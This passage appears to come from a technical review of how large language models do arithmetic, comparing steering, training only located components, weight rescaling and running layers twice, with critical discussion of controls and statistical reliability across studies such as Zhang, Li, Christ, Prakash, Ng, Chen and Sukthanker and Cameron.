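The direction of a change was easiest to predict. Using probes trained only on plain sums, the researchers could predict which month Llama would name after steering. Weekdays were less predictable, because the researchers had to try different ways of numbering them.

The size of the push was harder to predict, and both Feucht and colleagues and Yudin set it by experiment. *The Shape of Addition* offers a partial way to estimate it, at least for carries. To find the carry into a column, the researchers divide the total of the next column to the right by 10, the one after that by 100, and so on, then add the results and take the whole-number part. If those totals are 14 and 11, the value is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. Models make most of their carry errors when this value is close to a whole number, because a small error in the value can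 then change the carry.

The researchers then pushed Qwen3-4B's last-layer vector towards a higher or lower carry. In two examples where the model had the wrong digit and the value was close to 2, pushes of −0.1 and +0.3 corrected the digit. Two correct answers further from the boundary changed only at pushes of about 0.5 in either direction. These are only four examples, but they fit the theory. No single push would work for every problem, because the two wrong answers needed opposite pushes. Choosing the direction requires knowing whether the model missed a carry or added one that wasn't there.

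Side effects were the least predictable. Yudin could not have predicted from the location of Llama's adder that steering four more layers would reduce his success on months from 60% to zero. The tests also provide little evidence about effects outside arithmetic. Yudin tested unrelated questions when he deleted the circles, but he reports no such test for steering.

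## Training only the parts that do arithmetic

Training changes a model's weights, so unlike most steering, it can help the model with problems nobody has solved for it. Several teams have tried to train only the parts of a model that do arithmetic or maths, hoping to improve those skills without harming others. They score each component by its effect on maths answers, then train or rescale only the highest-scoring ones.

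The fairest way to test whether the choice of parts mattered is to compare the results with those from training randomly chosen parts of the same size. Researchers more often compare with training the whole model, which can do worse for reasons unrelated to where the model does arithmetic, such as losing other skills.

### Training the heads that fetch the numbers

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tried an early version of this on LLaMA2-7B. They paired prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions that contain no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They then copied one attention head's output at a time from the second prompt into a run on the first, and scored the head by

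score = (patched logit − original logit) / original logit

using the logit of the right answer. Patching the head they highlight lowered the logit by 14%. The heads that lowered it by more than 5% were mostly in layers 12 to 17 (counting from 0), and they attended to the numbers or the operator. So they probably deliver the inputs to later MLPs, which do the calculating.

The team trained the top 32 of the model's 1,024 heads, about 1% of its weights, on four sets of maths problems: GSM8K and three sets of shorter word problems, AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP. MMLU and CSQA test general abilities.

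| Test | Untrained | All weights trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6% | 24.6% | 27.4% |
| AddSub | 30.5% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| SingleEq | 65.4% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| SVAMP | 34.7% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| MMLU | 46.0% | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| CSQA | 59.8% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

Training the whole model lowered its score on each general test by more than 5 points, while training only the 32 heads barely lowered its scores. But on AddSub, which needs only addition and subtraction, training the whole model improved the score more than training the heads did.

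To test how much the top heads matter, Zhang and colleagues removed them, and accuracy fell sharply. Removing heads in random order lowered it by no more than about 2%. But they don't report training random heads, so their results show that training 1% of the weights can be enough, not that it has to be these particular weights. Training 32 random heads would also have left 99% of the weights unchanged, and might have protected general knowledge just as well.

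They also tried training three MLPs along with the heads. This multiplied the number of trained weights by seven, but raised GSM8K accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered MMLU by 1.2. If MLPs do the calculating, as the team believes, one might have expected a larger gain on GSM8K. One possible reason is that few of the remaining errors were calculation errors.

### A learning rate for each component

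Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, train every component but at different speeds. They first estimate each component's causal effect on expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2). They then set its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to

rate = full rate × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

where s is the component's score and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores. The component with the highest score trains at the full rate, and the one with the lowest doesn't train at all. Since some scores are negative, a component with no effect still trains. If scores ran from −1 to 4, for example, it would train at a fifth of the full rate. So the method favours the located parts but doesn't isolate them.

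The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on expressions with two or three operations, then tested it on longer ones. The model had to answer without writing out steps. All operands and results were single digits, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. "Selected heads" is Zhang and colleagues' method.

| Operations | Untrained | Everything at the full rate | Selected heads | Rates set by score |
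|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 77% | 82% | 86% |
| 5 | 29% | 52% | 55% | 64% |
| 6 | 18% | 30% | 32% | 45% |
| 7 | 15% | 22% | 24% | 33% |

Setting learning rates by score also beat ordinary training in four other small Qwen and Llama models. Part of the advantage might come from smaller steps, regardless of which components they are applied to. When the team doubled the full rate, ordinary training fell to 11% or 12% on every test, while the new method still reached 69% on four operations. But ordinary training at a fifth of the usual rate got only 73% on four operations, so smaller steps alone don't seem to explain the difference.

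A better control would shuffle the same learning rates among the components at random. Li and colleagues report no such control, and no tests of other abilities. Still, this is the cleanest test of calculation among these studies, because the model doesn't have to interpret a story. With single digits, the hard part is probably applying the operations in the right order and keeping track of intermediate results, rather than adding two numbers, so improving addition in one layer might not help much.

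### Rescaling weights without training

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, skip training and multiply selected weights by a constant. They score each weight by

score = |weight| × size of the activation it multiplies

where the size is the activation's length (its L2 norm) over the tokens of a prompt, and they add up the scores over a set of prompts. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2 scores only 1. They take the top few per cent of weights for GSM8K problems, then discard any that are also in the top few per cent for a reading or general knowledge test.

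The team tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the selected weights to zero destroyed performance on GSM8K but lowered scores on the general tests only slightly, about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights did. In Llama-3.2-1B, these weights made up less than 2% of the model. Multiplying selected weights by 1.1 in the smaller models, and by 1.01 in Llama-3.1-8B, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points without lowering general test scores.

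The removal result is much stronger than the improvement. The researchers tested on 200 GSM8K questions, so a gain of 3 to 6 points is only 6 to 12 more correct answers. They repeated the experiment with five different selections of weights, but always on the same 200 questions. They also searched for the best multiplier and share of weights, apparently using test questions, which tends to exaggerate a gain.

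Christ and colleagues rescaled random weights for comparison. This helped some models too, but less consistently. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter, although some of the gain in a given model may come from slightly rescaling weights, regardless of which ones.

### Starting from the word where a solution goes wrong

In all three studies, the researchers looked for parts that matter when the model does maths. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, look for parts that would have prevented a particular mistake. They used GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills in different names and numbers. Their method works as follows:

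1. Generate a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. One is the solution the model writes when it always picks the likeliest token. The other comes from sampling less likely tokens.
2. Find the token that decides the outcome. Give the model the first token of the sampled solution, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish each time with its likeliest tokens. The deciding token is the first that flips the final answer.
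3. Search for components that favour the better token at that point. Each component gets a mask value m from 0 to 1, and its output becomes (1 + m) times the original. Training adjusts only the mask values.
4. Train the selected components to raise the better token's lead over the worse one. Take up to 50 steps and keep the version that does best on 400 validation problems.

In one example, the model correctly works out that 29 of 67 children are boys and notes that 6 girls were absent. It reaches the right answer if the next words are "but the" and a wrong one if they are "but no".

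The search in step 3 minimises

−(logit of better token − logit of worse token) + λ × (sum of all m)

The first term rewards doubling the outputs that support the better token. The second penalizes every component that is switched on, so a larger λ leaves fewer switched on. The components are MLP neurons and the query, key and value parts of attention heads. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, and values determine what it copies.

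The "but the" example involves no calculation, which is typical. Prakash and colleagues read the wrong solutions and found that most errors were in logic, not arithmetic. The selected components therefore help with word problems, but may have little to do with adding.

The team also ran the method without a mask, training any component on the same deciding tokens. A second comparison used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. The gains are in percentage points:

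| Model | Before training | Selected parts | Any part | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | +7.4 | +6.8 | +4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | +11.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | +4.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | +5.5 | +6.7 | +0.7 |

On average, training only the selected parts gained 7.2 points and letting any part change gained 7.5, so choosing components did not improve accuracy. The choice of token mattered more. A simpler version of step 2 uses the first token where the two solutions differ, whether or not it decides the outcome. With no mask, using the deciding token instead added 2.2 to 3.0 points in every model.

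The mask didn't clearly protect other abilities either. When the team trained on the deciding token, scores on TriviaQA, a truthfulness test and two parts of MMLU changed by −0.6 to +2.0 points, with or without the mask. With the simpler choice of token, the mask may have helped the Gemma models. Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA without the mask and 0.4 with it, and Gemma-2-2B lost 1.6 points on the truthfulness test without the mask and 0.7 with it.

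The comparison with LoRA is less informative because LoRA used different training data and was sensitive to its learning rate. In Gemma-2-9B, LoRA reached 85.0% at the best rate and 60.1% at the worst. The training and test problems also came from the same 100 templates, so some of the gain may come from learning those templates. The researchers don't report results on other word problems.

### What random selection would have to show

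The four studies are easier to compare side by side. Changes are in percentage points.

| Study and model | What changes | Gain | Broader training | Random parts of equal size | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 32 heads, about 1% of weights | +12.8 on GSM8K | +10.0 | Removed, but not trained | −0.2 and +0.4 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nearly everything, at different rates | +41 on four operations | +32 | Not tested | Not tested |
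| Christ and colleagues, five models | A few per cent of weights at most | +3 to +6 on GSM8K | Not tested | Helped some models | Little change |
| Prakash and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% of components | +7.4 on GSM-Symbolic | +6.8 | Not tested | −0.3 to +2.0 |

Only Christ and colleagues compare the gain with that from random parts of the same size, and they didn't train anything. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) includes a stricter control for training. It compares several ways of choosing which parameters to train, including a random choice with the same distribution of sizes, and one of its tasks is arithmetic. It argues that the parts that matter before training are a poor guide to those that will matter afterwards. Its method instead estimates which parts will matter after training, and yields a circuit closer to the fully trained model's. If this is right, locating Llama's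 adder before training may not identify the best weights to train.

Training a small set of weights can also work well when the set was chosen without looking for an arithmetic circuit. *TopoTuner* (2026) uses a topological measure to choose which attention weights to train. Its best configurations, with about 7% to 8% of the weights, reached 61.2% on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.6% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 60.7% and 86.3% for training everything. In Mistral-7B, training the selected weights did worse than training everything, at 52.9% against 59.6%. So when training a few located parts matches full training, this is weak evidence that they are the parts that do arithmetic.

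Changing only a few parts of a model doesn't guarantee few side effects. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a simplified attention model that learns two tasks. During training, a head that carries neither task's own feature sometimes learns a feature that interferes with the first task. Deleting that head improves performance on the first task but worsens performance on the second by about three times as much.

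### Where the selected parts are

None of these methods picks out a single layer. The method of Zhang and colleagues comes closest, since the most important heads it selects are mainly in six neighbouring layers of LLaMA2-7B. But these heads fetch the numbers, and the addition happens elsewhere.

Prakash and colleagues don't report which layers their components are in, but there are too many to fit in a narrow band of layers. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 16 query heads per layer, the mask selected 337 heads on average, so they must span at least 22 of its 42 layers. In Gemma-2-2B, it selected about 180 of 208 query heads, which must span at least 23 of its 26 layers.

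These counts also make the selection look less sparse. In the 0.17% figure for Gemma-2-9B, an MLP neuron and a query head each count as one component, but the neuron has about 10,750 weights and the query head about 917,500. The selected components contain roughly 7% of the model's weights.

Christ and colleagues found that the weights they identified as maths weights were spread about evenly across all layers of Llama-3.2-1B, and they suggest that maths ability is spread evenly too. Their method partly guarantees this result, because it ranks weights within each layer and takes the same top percentage from each. It also discards weights shared with other tasks, which could have made the layers uneven but didn't. But a ranking within layers can't show whether one layer matters more than another.

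Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, hypothesise that reasoning depends mainly on the output projection, the matrix in each layer that combines the attention heads' outputs and writes the result to the residual stream. They think other parts contribute more to fluent dialogue. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output projections hold about 537 million weights, or 7% of the model, divided equally among its 32 layers. So even if the hypothesis is correct, it identifies a type of weight and not a layer.

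Shao and Wu describe some of their evidence as circumstantial. Their hypothesis also concerns reasoning in general, and a model may plan a solution with one kind of component and do the arithmetic with another. The hypothesis can therefore be true even though removing the attention part of Llama's layer 18 does little harm to maths and removing its MLP does a lot of harm.

### Training gains and removal damage, layer by layer

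The most direct way to test whether location predicts gains would be to train each layer alone on maths problems, then compare the gain from training it with the damage from removing it. Researchers have trained and removed individual layers, but no published study seems to have compared the two effects for maths.

The nearest substitute combines results from separate studies. *DiaBlo* (2025) presents a method that trains only the diagonal blocks of each weight matrix, and in one experiment applies it to eight neighbouring layers of Llama-3-8B at a time and measures accuracy on GSM8K. The last column adds what other experiments on the Llama 8B models found in those layers. Layers are numbered from 0.

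| Layers trained | GSM8K accuracy | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.7% | Early processing; removing the MLP of layer 2 makes Llama fail completely |
| 8–15 | 58.9% | The second number of a plain sum reaches the last token in layer 15 |
| 16–23 | 40.5% | The first number arrives in layer 16, and layer 18 contains the 28 addition neurons |
| 24–31 | 31.6% | The answer becomes the top candidate, in most cases |

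Training layers 16 to 23, where the addition happens, did not produce the largest gain. It left the model 20 points behind the version with layers 0 to 7 trained, although plain sums don't need any transfer of numbers between tokens in those early layers. Layers 15 and 18, the two that Nepal and colleagues found to be critical by removing them, fall in blocks with very different results.

There are good reasons for early layers to respond better to training. A change in layer 3 can affect every later layer, including the adder, while a change in layer 20 affects only the last few. The early layers also help the model understand word problems, and most mistakes on GSM8K with ordinary numbers are reasoning errors.

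This comparison is inconclusive. Each block has eight layers, so layer 18 might still respond well if trained alone. It might also respond better to training on bare sums. The removal experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model. *DiaBlo* also trains a particular subset of weights, and other methods might work better on other layers.

The training method can make a large difference to how concentrated the gains are in one layer. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) trained each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers alone on a pronoun test, a test of cause and effect, and DROP, a reading test with some questions that need counting or arithmetic. With ordinary training, many early and middle layers produced substantial gains, and no single layer consistently accounted for the whole gain. With a method that estimates the weight changes from forward passes alone, one layer could recover most of the gain from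 training the full model. The damage from removing a layer doesn't depend on which method is used later, so it couldn't have predicted both patterns.

Two studies of other skills also found that different measures of a layer's importance disagree:

- *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model to rank documents. Adapting the attention part of just one layer, along with the MLPs, gave nearly the same gain almost everywhere, with layers 14 and 29 standing out. But leaving heads out of the full training hurt most in layers 7 to 19 and 26 to 29.
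- *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) looked at sentiment, question answering and translation. The layers whose attention patterns changed most in training were not necessarily those with the greatest causal effect on the answer.

The first result makes sense if several layers can learn the same improvement. Training any one of them then helps, and leaving one out of training does little harm because the others compensate. If arithmetic behaves similarly, removing layers could easily identify the one that does the adding, even though training that layer would work no better than training many others.

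### No forecasts of the gain

The researchers in the four main studies used their scores to choose which parts to change, then reported the results without having forecast any gains. The scores may still predict which parts are worth training first. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the top 8 heads, GSM8K accuracy rose by 10.8 points, compared with 12.8 for the top 32, and training 64 heads brought no further improvement. But the same pattern would appear if training any 8 heads were enough to get most of the possible gain from the training data. Training the 8 lowest-ranked heads would have distinguished these explanations.

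The best multiplier for rescaling is no easier to predict from the location of the weights. In Phi 1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B, Christ and colleagues got their best results with a multiplier of 1.1 on GSM8K but 1.025 on the harder MATH problems.

A model's error rate before training may be a better guide to how much it will gain. When Prakash and colleagues trained the selected parts, the error rate fell by 17% to 21% in three of the four models and by 38% in the fourth, Gemma-2-9B. A forecast that training would remove about a fifth of the errors would have been close for the first three, but would have predicted only about half of Gemma-2-9B's gain. This forecast requires no information about circuits, but it is based on only four models and was chosen after seeing their results.

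Importance scores can also mislead when used to distribute training capacity. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) tested this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, using gradients to measure how strongly training pushes on each layer. The top 30% of layers accounted for only 35.7% of the total importance, barely more than the 30% expected if all layers were equal. Shrinking the LoRA matrices in low-scoring layers lowered accuracy on the evaluation, even though the reward during training stayed the same. The paper suggests that these layers handle tasks such as formatting and numerical precision, which the model already does well unless it has too little capacity for them.

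The length of training matters too. Du and colleagues found that short reinforcement learning on maths mostly improved formatting. When they restarted from an apparent plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They also sampled 64 answers from an untrained Qwen maths model to each of 29 GSM8K problems that it solved only after training. They concluded that training had mainly made correct solutions more likely, rather than creating new ones. A forecast of the gains from training a located circuit would therefore have to account for how long the training lasts and how often the model already finds the right answer.

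## Running a layer or a block of layers twice

Looping runs a layer, or a block of neighbouring layers, more than once in each forward pass. It requires no training, and unlike most steering it doesn't need a target answer, so it could help with new problems straight away. If one layer did all of a model's arithmetic, and repeating a layer improved its computation, repeating that layer should help arithmetic more than repeating any other part of the network.

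The looping studies below test whether extra passes help at all, and whether it is better to repeat one layer or a whole block. None of them runs the obvious test, which would be to run layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting from 0) twice and measure the model's accuracy on sums.

### What happens on the second pass

Let F(h) be what a layer or block adds to the vector h. The simplest kind of loop, which researchers call naive, feeds the output straight back in:

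h₁ = h + F(h)

h₂ = h₁ + F(h₁)

Both passes use the same weights, but the input to the second pass already contains what the layer added on the first. If the layer adds the same thing again, the loop only doubles its contribution, which could correct some sums and make others wrong.

After layer 18 adds 6 and 8, the vector contains 14 in the same kind of circular code as the original numbers, so a second pass might also treat 14 as another number to add. This could help with longer sums, since a one-layer adder can otherwise add only once per pass at each position. But the layer would also need the next number, and for plain sums, attention in layers 15 and 16 fetches the numbers. Looping over layers 15 to 18 therefore seems more promising than looping over layer 18 alone.

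Later layers may not cope well with a vector that has been through the same block twice. To reduce this problem, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, replace one full step with K smaller ones:

next h = h + F(h)/K

For example, suppose h is a single number and the block moves it halfway to 10. Starting from 2, an ordinary pass gives 6, and a second full pass gives 8. Damping the loop by taking two half-sized steps instead gives 4 and then 5.5, which is much closer to the 6 that later layers normally receive. If F(h) is the same on both passes, the half-sized steps add up to exactly one ordinary pass, so a damped loop can only help if the first step changes F(h).

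Chen and colleagues justify damping by treating the block as a rough approximation to a smooth path, which smaller steps should follow more closely. But in their tests, standard methods that follow such paths more accurately gave worse results than simple damping. In a tiny demonstration network, damping reduced the error of two passes from 2.88 to 0.36, but the error without a loop was only 0.015.

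Looping also makes every token more expensive. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, give the cost of running m of a model's N layers a second time as

cost relative to the original = (N + m)/N

Repeating one of Llama's 32 layers would add about 3% more layer passes, and repeating 9 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B adds 25%. In measurements of loops that add 25% more layer passes, each token took 22% to 26% longer.

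### One layer or seven

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), David Noel Ng, an independent developer writing as dnhkng, describes repeating layers in Qwen2-72B. Repeating a single layer almost never helped, but duplicating a block of seven middle layers produced the top model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Ng compares the seven layers to a recipe, in which repeating one step achieves little. He chose the block using difficult maths questions and a test of emotional understanding, not the leaderboard's own tests, so the ranking wasn't a result of tuning to them.

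Ng then tested Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers. He ran every possible block twice and scored each version on 16 maths questions and 16 social scenarios. Repeating the best block, layers 24 to 34, raised the maths score by 0.120 and the social scenario score by 0.090, and added 17% to the number of layer passes.

He also tested each layer on its own, running it between two and eight times. Running layer 10 three times gave the best maths result, raising the score from 0.876 to 0.954. The best single layer for the social scenarios raised that score by only 0.013 and lowered the maths score by 0.041.

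Sixteen questions are too few to choose reliably among thousands of versions, so Ng retested about 400 of the best on larger sets. The new maths set had 60 square roots, 30 cube roots and 30 multiplications, and the other had 139 social scenarios. Only four versions offered the best available combined score for their size:

| Layers run twice | Extra layer passes | Change in maths score | Change in emotional score |
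|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31–33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 |

In this model, repeating a single layer gives most of the benefit, unlike in Qwen2-72B. But layer 33 doesn't look like an arithmetic layer, because repeating it improved the emotional score five times as much as the maths score. Layer 10, the best single layer for maths in the first scan, isn't among the four. The largest maths gain in the table is only about 3 questions out of 120.

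Layer 33 also shows how unreliable the small tests were. No single layer gained more than 0.013 on the 16 social scenarios, but layer 33 gained 0.095 on the 139 scenarios. Even the larger gains may be somewhat too high, because Ng chose the four versions from 397 using the same questions he reports results on.

Ng argues that middle layers tolerate repetition because their input and output vectors have a similar, language-neutral form, so the layers can process their own output. He compared the model's internal vectors for four sentences, two in English and their Chinese translations. Through most of the middle layers, translations resembled each other more than different sentences in the same language did. Ng's explanation doesn't involve arithmetic, and if it is right, a block could be safe to repeat whatever it computes.

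### Fifty problems and many blocks

In a replication from March 2026, running layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B twice raised accuracy on GSM8K from 0.48 to 0.64. That is a large gain, but the test had only 50 problems, so it amounts to 32 correct answers instead of 24. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.64 × 0.36/50) ≈ 0.10

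The gain is about 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to +0.35, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

If both versions answered the same 50 problems, comparing them problem by problem would be more informative than comparing their accuracies. The two accuracies would be the same whether the loop corrected 8 answers and spoiled none or corrected 12 and spoiled 4. But if the loop were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time.

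Searching for the best block makes lucky results more likely. Suppose someone tests 50 blocks on the same 50 problems, and repeating any of them leaves the model's true accuracy at 0.48. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.07. If the results were independent, the best block would on average appear to gain about 0.16, the same as the Devstral result. Results on the same problems aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but a gain that could be due to luck is why a winning block needs a test on new problems.

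Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in their own results. Repeating layers 8 to 11 of Qwen3-0.6B raised average accuracy on 16 tests by 1.3 percentage points but lowered it by 1.2 points on MMLU, which they had held out for checking. Repeating layers 7 to 10 of Qwen3-1.7B raised the 16-test average by 0.9 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.4.

A search can also select a loop that makes the model worse. Sukthanker and Cameron first searched for good loops by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In Qwen3-1.7B, the winning loop lowered perplexity by 17.1%, but raising the unlooped model's temperature, which makes it less confident, lowered it by 27.4%. When each version used its own best temperature, the looped model's perplexity was 12.2% higher than the original's. The loop also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 59.2%. For their later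 searches, they used the temperature-corrected perplexity.

### Repeating layers without training

More systematic tests of loops in ordinary models have found little benefit. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) used a naive loop to run every possible block of Gemma-2-2B three times, and tested each looped version on WinoGrande, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Every looped version did worse than the original, and some did barely better than guessing. Ng's results come from larger models and mostly from only two passes, so this doesn't refute them.

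The team then averaged the block's successive outputs to keep the vector closer to its usual range. With the best block, WinoGrande accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.5%. The same block raised GSM8K accuracy from 25.0% to between 26.0% and 26.4%, depending on the averaging method. These gains are at most about one standard error. Random noise of the same size slightly lowered both scores, which is weak evidence that the loops do something useful.

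Lys and colleagues also looped Llama-3-8B, but they report no GSM8K result for it. On the other tests, some scores rose slightly and others fell.

Chen and colleagues compared blocks of different sizes around the middle of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. They ran each block twice with damping and averaged 16 general tests:

| Layers run twice | Change in average accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
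| 14 | +0.18 |
| 13–14 | +0.06 |
| 13–15 | +0.21 |
| 12–15 | +0.55 |
| 11–16 | −0.82 |
| 8–19 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

Repeating four layers gave a higher average score than repeating one, but the researchers warn that this average isn't reliable for differences below one point. They also tested only one choice of single layer in this comparison, so repeating a different one might have done better. The clearest result is that repeating too much of the network hurts performance.

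Their largest gains were on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, such as a rise from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On MMLU, high-school maths scores rose by more than 5 points in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B. This is a little encouraging for arithmetic, but it was among the largest gains in 57 subjects, and the base model's average over all subjects fell slightly.

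Chen and colleagues say they did no tuning for individual tests, but an appendix describes a search over about 720 combinations of settings and tests. Their experiment on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters is a fairer check, because they fixed the block in advance. They report gains of 0.2 to 1.1 points on eight tests for this model, but they ran 19 tests and list only those on which at least one of two versions of the loop gained.

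Whether repetition helps may depend on how a model acquired its layers. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, studied models that start shallow and gain copies of their middle layers during training. Running a block of four middle layers a second time doubled accuracy on one word-copying task in some cases, although nobody had trained the models to loop. An ordinary model of the same size rarely improved. The first extra pass brought the largest improvement, and more than two extra passes often reduced accuracy.

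A likely reason is that neighbouring blocks in a grown model began as copies of each other, so a block's output may already resemble input it can use. The tests required copying words and tracking variables, as in "a=3, b=8, c=a", but not addition. Locating the adder wouldn't have revealed this difference between the two kinds of model.

Kapl and colleagues also trained their 1.7-billion-parameter models to run a block of layers a second time during the last stage of pretraining. Repeating layers 8 to 11 of 24 raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.6% to 12.6% in the ordinary model and from 13.3% to 17.4% in the grown one. Repeating layers 12 to 15 gave smaller gains in both. The models with and without the loop were trained on the same data, but the looped models did more computation per token.

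### A trained block against trained layers

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison between repeating a block and repeating its layers separately. The paper's models choose from a list of answers in a single forward pass, so they can't write out intermediate steps. In one task, a story describes where objects are relative to each other, and the model must work out the relation between two of them. Training stories had up to five statements, and the harder test stories had six to ten.

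The team mainly studied Von, a 28-layer model with 395 million parameters. They trained it with a damped loop over layers 9 to 17, using one to four passes. With four passes, it answered 85.7% of questions about the longer stories correctly, compared with 70.6% for a version trained without the loop. Training the unlooped version for six times as long raised its accuracy only to 74.9%. Adding the loop to the unlooped version after its normal training gave 70.7%, so the benefit required training with the loop.

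On separate development data, the researchers then trained versions that split the nine layers into smaller groups. Each version ran every layer four times, so all of them did the same amount of computation:

| How layers 9–17 repeat | Gain over one pass on longer stories (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As one block of nine | +8.7 |
| As blocks of four and five | +7.9 |
| As three blocks of three | +5.9 |
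| As four pairs and a single layer | +4.0 |
| Each layer separately | +1.5 |

Repeating all 28 layers separately also gained only 1.5 points. Berghaus and colleagues think the block does better because its later layers can pass information back to its earlier ones, which doesn't happen when each layer repeats on its own.

All nine layers still repeat in the last row, so it doesn't show what happens when only one does. The task also isn't arithmetic. But the explanation would apply to a calculation with several steps, in which one layer adds two numbers and an earlier layer must then fetch the next one. If Llama worked this way, repeating only the layer that adds would leave out fetching the next number, which the second step also needs.

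### Looped models and their twins

A looped model may beat its starting model because of the extra training or computation, and not because looping is a good use of either. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore gave each looped model they trained an unlooped twin. The twin started from the same model and trained on the same data, in the same order and for the same number of steps. They then measured two differences:

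gain at equal size = looped accuracy − twin's accuracy

gain at equal compute = looped accuracy − best unlooped accuracy at no greater cost

The second comparison lets the unlooped model use the saved computation in other ways, such as writing longer answers. A loop is worth using only if both differences are positive.

The table shows their main results at equal size. The p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the loop had no effect. "Short" training used 100 million tokens, and "long" training used 400 to 464 million. Scores after short training are averages of GSM8K and MATH-500. Scores after long training also include two years of the AIME maths competition and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

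| Model and training | Without loop | With loop | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, short | 44.2% | 48.3% | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, short | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, short | 86.5% | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, long | 59.7% | 59.7% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, long | 67.6% | 66.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training, GSM8K only | 89.4% | 91.4% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training, MATH-500 only | 76.0% | 76.6% | 0.74 |

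Only the smallest model clearly gained from looping. Part of its improvement came from finishing more answers, because small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Ending the reasoning shortly before the limit, so that the model has to answer, fixes much of this problem. This alone raised the unlooped 0.8-billion-parameter model from 44% to 54%, more than the loop did.

But the loop still helped when both models followed the rule. At equal compute, the looped model scored 57.3% and the best unlooped alternative 54.8%. With three times as much training data for both, they scored 64.1% and 60.2%. So finishing answers can't explain the whole gain, but the scores don't show whether the rest came from better arithmetic or better reasoning.

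The larger models had room to improve. After long training, the unlooped 9-billion-parameter model scored 12 to 13 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one on the competition problems, while the loop changed the smaller model's scores by less than a point. Sukthanker and Cameron estimated how much the loop should gain if accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute between these two sizes:

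(log 1.29 / log 2.25) × 7.9 ≈ 2.5 points

Here 1.29 is the loop's relative compute, 2.25 is the ratio of the two models' sizes, and 7.9 is the gap between their average scores. The measured gain was 0.0 ± 1.1 points, so the test could have detected a gain of the expected size.

More training doesn't always teach a model to use the extra passes. One training method designed for this purpose lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.3% to 51.0% when applied after its other training. Another experiment continued pretraining through the loop for up to 5.2 billion tokens. After about 0.5 billion tokens, looped models predicted text slightly better than their twins, but never as well as a twin that had used the same training compute.

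Berghaus and colleagues also found gains in a model with 4 billion parameters, which may seem to conflict with these results. The difference may arise because Sukthanker and Cameron's models write out their reasoning over many forward passes, while the decision models get only one. If so, looping might help more with a long calculation that a model must finish in one pass than with GSM8K.

The loop added to Qwen3-8B without training is the closest test of a targeted gain in a finished model. Its 2-point improvement on GSM8K isn't statistically significant (p = 0.06), but that doesn't show that the loop has no effect. A slower loop in the same model improved GSM8K by about 4 points, which is statistically significant, at an estimated 1.74 times the decoding time.

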